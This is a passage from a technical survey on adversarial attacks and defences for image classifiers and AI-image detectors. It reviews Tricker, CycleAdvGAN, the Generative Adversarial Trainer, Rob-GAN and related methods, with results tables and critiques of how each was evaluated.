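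The main measure is recall, the share of AI-made pictures that a detector still identifies as AI-made, so lower recall means a stronger attack. Average recall was 90.4% before any attack. It fell to 0.7% when Tricker attacked the same detector and image model it had trained on. The iterative attacks MIG and MuMoDIG reduced it to 1.6% and 0.4%.

Tricker usually still fooled the detector it had trained against when the pictures came from image models it hadn't trained on. It did worst against the D³ detector on BigGAN pictures, where the detector's recall was still 42.6% after Tricker had trained on the other four sources. Awad and colleagues conclude that Tricker often learns weaknesses of the detector that don't depend on one image model.

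Transferring attacks to a different detector was much harder. Average recall was 68.0% against Tricker, 51.1% against MuMoDIG and 45.8% against MIG, so both iterative attacks transferred better than Tricker. The perturbation budgets don't match exactly, since the iterative attacks had an L∞ limit of 16/255 and Tricker had only the RMSE penalty. On two of the four detectors, MIG also changed the images considerably more than Tricker.

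The direction of transfer mattered more than the choice of attack. Perturbation generators trained against the RINE detector cut GramNet's recall to 6.2% on pictures from unfamiliar image models. When the generators were trained against GramNet instead, RINE still recognised 96.4% of the pictures.

JPEG compression makes Tricker's transfer look better than it is. Under Tricker's attack, the average recall of unfamiliar detectors fell from 68.0% without compression to 54.8% with it, but compression with no attack gave 55.1%. MIG still had an effect after compression, lowering recall to 46.4%.

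Tricker's clearest advantage was speed. It altered a picture in about 13 milliseconds, while MIG took between 0.4 and 16 seconds, depending on the detector. With training time included, Tricker was faster than MIG after about 600 pictures for the slowest detector and 8,000 for the fastest.

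## Training attack and defence together

The purifiers and attack generators described so far mostly trained against a fixed attack or classifier. APE-GAN learned from FGSM examples, and AdvGAN learned to fool a classifier with fixed weights. Researchers have also trained attack and defence together, in two ways. CycleAdvGAN trains an attack generator with a cleaning generator and does not change the classifier. Other methods, such as the Generative Adversarial Trainer, have no purifier and instead train the classifier on examples from a generator. The published tests of CycleAdvGAN include no adaptive attack, and at least one classifier trained against a generator failed badly under longer iterative attacks.

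### CycleAdvGAN's two generators

*Cycle-Consistent Adversarial GAN* (Jiang, Qiao and colleagues, 2019) builds on CycleGAN, which translates pictures from one style to another without matched pairs. Its model, CycleAdvGAN, treats clean images and adversarial examples as the two styles. The attack generator adds a perturbation to a clean image x, giving A(x). The cleaning generator adds a correction to an adversarial example x′, giving R(x′). The adversarial examples for training come from FGSM or the basic iterative method (BIM), which resembles PGD without the random start.

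Two discriminators push A(x) to look like the FGSM or BIM examples and R(x′) to look like clean images. The target model adds the CW attack's misclassification term with κ = 0, as in AdvGAN, which rewards a wrong label for A(x) and the correct label for R(x′). These losses alone would let a generator turn one digit into a realistic picture of another, so CycleAdvGAN adds a cycle loss:

‖R(A(x)) − x‖₁ + ‖A(R(x′)) − x′‖₁

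The first term is small when cleaning an attacked image restores the original, and the second is small when attacking a cleaned image recreates the adversarial example it came from.

The cycle loss makes the attacker and defender cooperate, although Jiang and colleagues describe them as fighting each other. Both generators minimise this loss, which steers the attack generator towards perturbations that the cleaner can already undo. An adaptive attacker would look for perturbations that survive cleaning. In the four-pixel example with the averaging purifier, the first term of the cycle loss is 0 for (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 0.1), which averaging removes, and 0.4 for (0.1, 0.1, −0.1, −0.1), which survives.

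### What the cleaner removed

The table gives accuracy in per cent, with L∞ budgets of 0.3 on MNIST and 0.03 on CIFAR-10. Jiang and colleagues trained CycleAdvGAN separately on FGSM and BIM examples.

| Images | MNIST, A | MNIST, B | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.9 | 99.1 | 85 | 84 |
| FGSM | 6.1 | 10.5 | 10.3 | 13.2 |
| FGSM, cleaned | 98.1 | 92.5 | 54.8 | 43.8 |
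| Attack generator trained on FGSM | 2.5 | 1.3 | 5.2 | 3.6 |
| BIM | 0.8 | 1.1 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| BIM, cleaned | 94.6 | 93.2 | 44.8 | 38.6 |
| Attack generator trained on BIM | 0.6 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The attack generators fooled the classifiers more often than the attacks they learned from, probably because their loss also includes the target model's response. The cleaner worked well on MNIST but restored only about half of the lost accuracy on CIFAR-10. APE-GAN had reached 73.6% accuracy under FGSM on CIFAR-10 with a budget three times as large, although with a different classifier. The experiments don't include a cleaner trained without an attack generator, so they provide no evidence that training the two together helps.

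Each cleaner in the table was tested only on the kind of attack it had trained on. The results therefore don't show whether a cleaner trained on FGSM removes BIM perturbations, or the reverse, even though Jiang and colleagues criticise earlier defences for working only against certain attacks. Their black-box tests change the network used to make the examples, but apparently not the attack. On MNIST, model B correctly labelled 46.5% of FGSM examples made on model A without the cleaner and 98% with it.

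On CIFAR-10, examples transferred from one network to the other were weaker than examples computed directly, but accuracy after cleaning was no higher, at 43.1% for FGSM and 33.7% for BIM. The cleaner may be damaging the images. The results don't include accuracy on cleaned, unattacked images, which would help settle this.

None of the attacks was adaptive. FGSM and BIM used the classifier's gradients without taking the cleaner into account. The results also omit the most obvious test, which is the cleaner against the attack generator. In the black-box tables, all four entries for the cleaner's accuracy on generated attacks contain an asterisk instead of a number. Even that test would have been easy, since the cycle loss trains the cleaner to undo that generator's perturbations.

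A harder test would be to train AdvGAN's generator through the cleaner and classifier together, replacing f(x + G(x)) in its loss with f(R(x + G(x))). The generator attacks on NRP described earlier didn't use this method, and their results still differed widely.

Zhou and colleagues' retrained APE-GAN and the diffusion purifier ADBM both learned from attacks on the purifier and classifier together, but those training examples came from gradient attacks rather than a second generator.

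### The Generative Adversarial Trainer

In adversarial training, the classifier learns from perturbed images with their correct labels. Lee, Han and Lee (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Trainer*, used a generator to produce the perturbations. For each image, the generator G receives the gradient Δ of the correct label's probability with respect to the pixels. It outputs a perturbation and minimises

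F(x + G(Δ))ᵧ + c · ‖G(Δ)‖₂²

where F(·)ᵧ is the classifier's probability for the correct label y. There is no fixed budget, so the constant c controls the perturbation's size. Suppose the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, and a perturbation of L2 length 0.5 lowers it to 0.3. With c = 1, the loss falls from 0.9 to 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55, and the perturbation is worthwhile. With c = 10, it would rise to 2.8, so the generator would do better to output nothing.

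The classifier minimises the average of its cross-entropy on the clean image and on the perturbed one. Each round of training has two steps:

1. Hold the classifier fixed and update the generator once.
2. Hold the generator fixed, draw a new batch of images, and update the classifier once.

Lee and colleagues argue that one generator step is enough if the classifier changes slowly, because the generator then stays close to its best response. Their settings don't obviously meet this condition, since the classifier's learning rate was 1,000 times the generator's.

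The clearest benefit was on clean images, where average accuracy over 50 training runs rose from 77.5% to 80.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 44.3% to 50.4% on CIFAR-100. Adversarial training on fast-gradient examples gave at most 78.1% and 45.7%. Lee and colleagues deliberately used a small classifier, which leaves more room for improvement than a large one. Training took three to four times as long as with the fast gradient method.

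The robustness tests used only one-step gradient attacks with an L2 limit, computed on either the classifier itself or another network. The classifier trained with the generator resisted them better than one trained on FGSM examples. But a network can resist FGSM and still fail under PGD, so these tests don't show how well the method works against iterative attacks.

### Rob-GAN

Liu and Hsieh (2019), in *Rob-GAN*, trained a generator alongside an attacker and a classifier. The generator takes random noise and a class label, as in an ordinary conditional GAN, and produces new images instead of perturbations. The attacker uses PGD to create the perturbations.

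The discriminator has two outputs, one for whether an image is real and one for its class. In each round, PGD perturbs a batch of real images to fool the current discriminator. The discriminator then learns to distinguish these images from generated ones and to classify the real images correctly despite the perturbations. The generator learns to make images that the discriminator labels as real and assigns to the intended class.

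After this joint training, the discriminator drops the real-or-generated task and trains only as a classifier, with the loss

average over real images of ℓ(f(x_adv), y) + λ · average over generated images of ℓ(f(x_adv), y)

where x_adv is the PGD example computed from each image and λ sets the weight of the generated ones.

Liu and Hsieh wanted the extra images because adversarial training generalises poorly. In their experiments, the classifier's loss became insensitive to small changes around training images but grew steadily more sensitive around test images. A generator can supply any number of new images to train on. They report that adding the attacker also helped the GAN, making its training converge three to seven times faster.

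Under PGD on CIFAR-10, Rob-GAN's advantage over ordinary adversarial training grew with the perturbation budget, ε. With pixels scaled from 0 to 1, Rob-GAN raised accuracy from 69.2% to 70.4% at ε = 0.01, from 53.7% to 57.4% at 0.02, and from 23.6% to 30.3% at 0.04. (The paper's budgets are twice as large because it scales pixels from −1 to 1.) Clean accuracy was almost the same (81.1% compared with 81.5%), so this looks like a real gain in robustness.

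The gain on 143 ImageNet classes seems to be a general improvement in classification. Clean accuracy rose from 20.1% to 32.4%, and accuracy at ε = 0.015 rose from 8.3% to 13.7%. Both classifiers kept about 42% of their clean accuracy at that budget.

Rob-GAN's classifier trains against an iterative attack, so it is not at risk of learning to resist only a generator's perturbations. Researchers have also continued to add generated images to adversarial training. For example, the adversarially trained classifier in Li and colleagues' 2024 comparison used about 50 million generated images.

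### Training on pairs of generated images

The latent-pair attack looks for two similar generated images that a classifier labels differently. In the Robust Manifold Defense, Jalal and colleagues train the classifier to treat such pairs alike. In its general form, the classifier minimises

μ · max over z and z′ of ℓ( C(G(z)), C(G(z′)) ) + (1 − μ) · average loss on the training images, with ‖G(z) − G(z′)‖ ≤ 2η + 2ε

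where μ balances the two terms, ε is the perturbation budget, and every real image should lie within η of something the generator can produce. A perturbed image can then lie up to η + ε from the generator's range. The nearest generated images to the original and to its perturbed version can therefore be η + ε + (η + ε) = 2η + 2ε apart.

This bound explains why the method needs a good generator. With ε = 1.5 and a perfect generator, η is 0 and the two images can be at most 3 apart. With η = 1 the limit rises to 5, and the search may find pairs whose true classes differ. Jalal and colleagues warn that a poor generator would make the classifier overly defensive and could reduce its robustness on real images.

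For MNIST they used the decoder of a variational auto-encoder instead of a GAN, and combined the pairs with PGD training:

1. Train a classifier on PGD examples with an L2 budget of 1.5.
2. Find 50 pairs of similar generated images that the classifier treats differently, and make one small update that brings its outputs for each pair closer together.
3. Train on PGD examples for five more passes through the data.
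4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about ten times.

The next table gives accuracy in per cent under 40-step PGD. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that also penalises differences between the classifier's outputs for clean and perturbed images. All three classifiers were trained with a perturbation budget of 1.5.

| L2 budget | PGD training | TRADES | Robust Manifold Defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 89.93 | 91.88 | 96.26 |
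| 2.5 | 76.09 | 69.59 | 95.21 |

At the training budget, the Robust Manifold Defense beats TRADES by 4.4 percentage points. It's surprising that the pairs make so much difference, because ten rounds use only about 500 of them, compared with some 2.7 million PGD examples. Jalal and colleagues suggest that the pairs move the classifier out of a poor solution, after which PGD training finds a better one. If so, a random change to the weights might work too, which would be worth testing. Using more pairs can make the classifier overfit to flaws in the generated images and end up guessing at random.

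The accuracy at the larger budget is also a reason for caution, because it falls by only one percentage point while the other two classifiers lose 14 and 22. The defence may be that robust, but accuracy would also stay high if PGD received poor gradients from this classifier. Increasing PGD from 40 to 100 steps barely changed the results, but more steps wouldn't fix poor gradients. A black-box attack, or a budget large enough to make any classifier fail, would be a better check.

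On photographs of faces, training against latent pairs cut the share of pairs that received different gender labels from 57% to 22%. The test used the same attack as the training, so the result doesn't establish robustness to other attacks.

### Resisting the generator but not longer attacks

Adversarial training should ideally prepare the classifier for the worst perturbation of each image. A generator can supply only the perturbations it has learned to make, and these can't raise the loss more than the worst ones within the same budget:

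average of L(f(x + G(x)), y) ≤ average of max over δ of L(f(x + δ), y)

Training the classifier reduces the left side, but its robustness depends on the right side. PGD may also miss the worst perturbation, but it runs a new search for each image using the classifier's current weights.

Suppose a generator has learned the perturbation (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 0.1) for the four-pixel classifier. If training changes the classifier's weights to 1, 1, 1 and 1, this perturbation no longer changes the score. An attacker who computes a new gradient can still darken every pixel by 0.1, which lowers the score by 0.4. Similarly, when Hayes and Danezis repeatedly retrained a classifier against universal perturbations, new generators kept finding perturbations that worked.

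*Robustness-via-Synthesis* (Baytaş and Deb, 2021) trains a generator and a classifier in turns, with one update each per batch. The generator turns 640 random numbers into a perturbation without receiving the image or its gradient. It learns to increase the optimal transport distance between the classifier's features for clean and perturbed images. This distance is the least total movement needed to turn one set of features into the other. The classifier learns to reduce it and to label the perturbed images correctly.

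This distance compares whole batches, so it can miss harmful changes. If a perturbation swapped the features of a cat and a dog, the two batches would still match and the distance would be zero. The generator therefore gets no reward for swapping features between classes, although this could fool the classifier completely.

Baytaş and Deb compared their classifier with others on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 8/255, taking some of the figures from the original papers. L2L and L2L-DA also train a classifier against an attack network. *A Direct Approach to Robust Deep Learning Using Adversarial Networks* (Wang and Yu, 2019) trains its classifier against a generator that adds noise to each image. The figures are accuracy in per cent, and a dash means no result is available.

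| Training attack | What the generator receives | No attack | FGSM | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 100 steps | CW, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | no generator | 87.3 | 62.6 | 47.3 | 45.3 | 46.5 |
| Wang and Yu | image | 91.1 | 72.8 | 44.3 | – | – |
| L2L | apparently image and gradient | 85.4 | – | – | 52.1 | 57.1 |
| L2L-DA | image, gradient and noise | 78.9 | 45.8 | 39.7 | 38.4 | 37.8 |
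| Baytaş and Deb | noise | 94.2 | 80.0 | 65.2 | 48.6 | 27.5 |

Baytaş and Deb's classifier has the highest accuracy under FGSM and 10-step PGD, but the lowest under the CW attack. Its accuracy falls by almost 17 percentage points when PGD increases from 10 to 100 steps, compared with two for the PGD-trained classifier. Wang and Yu's classifier is also more accurate than a PGD-trained classifier under FGSM, but less accurate under 10-step PGD.

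L2L and L2L-DA don't show the same collapse, perhaps because their attack networks receive the classifier's gradient and can learn to imitate PGD. L2L does better than PGD training under both 100-step attacks. Training against a generator can therefore produce real robustness, but probably only if the generator's perturbations are almost as strong as those of an iterative attack.

Baytaş and Deb's classifier is also vulnerable to transferred attacks. Its accuracy fell from 94.2% to 71.1% on 20-step PGD examples computed on an undefended network. Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained network had lost only about one percentage point in a similar test with 7-step examples.

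Baytaş and Deb's classifiers, trained against one generator, were less accurate against new generators than PGD-trained classifiers were. To test this, they trained new AdvGAN generators to fool the finished classifiers. On CIFAR-10, their classifier kept 72.4% accuracy and the PGD-trained one kept 85.0%. PGD training also gave higher accuracy on CIFAR-100, by less than one point, and on SVHN, by about five. AdvGAN alone would have been a poor test of robustness, since the classifier that kept 72.4% accuracy against it kept only 27.5% under the CW attack.

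The CW attack didn't reverse the ranking on every dataset. Under 100 steps, Baytaş and Deb's classifier scored 38.3% on CIFAR-100 and 46.3% on SVHN, compared with 22.9% and 41.6% for PGD training. A stronger attack could lower these figures further, since the tests don't include AutoAttack and the classifier's accuracy on SVHN fell from 70.2% to 54.0% when the PGD attack went from 7 to 100 steps.
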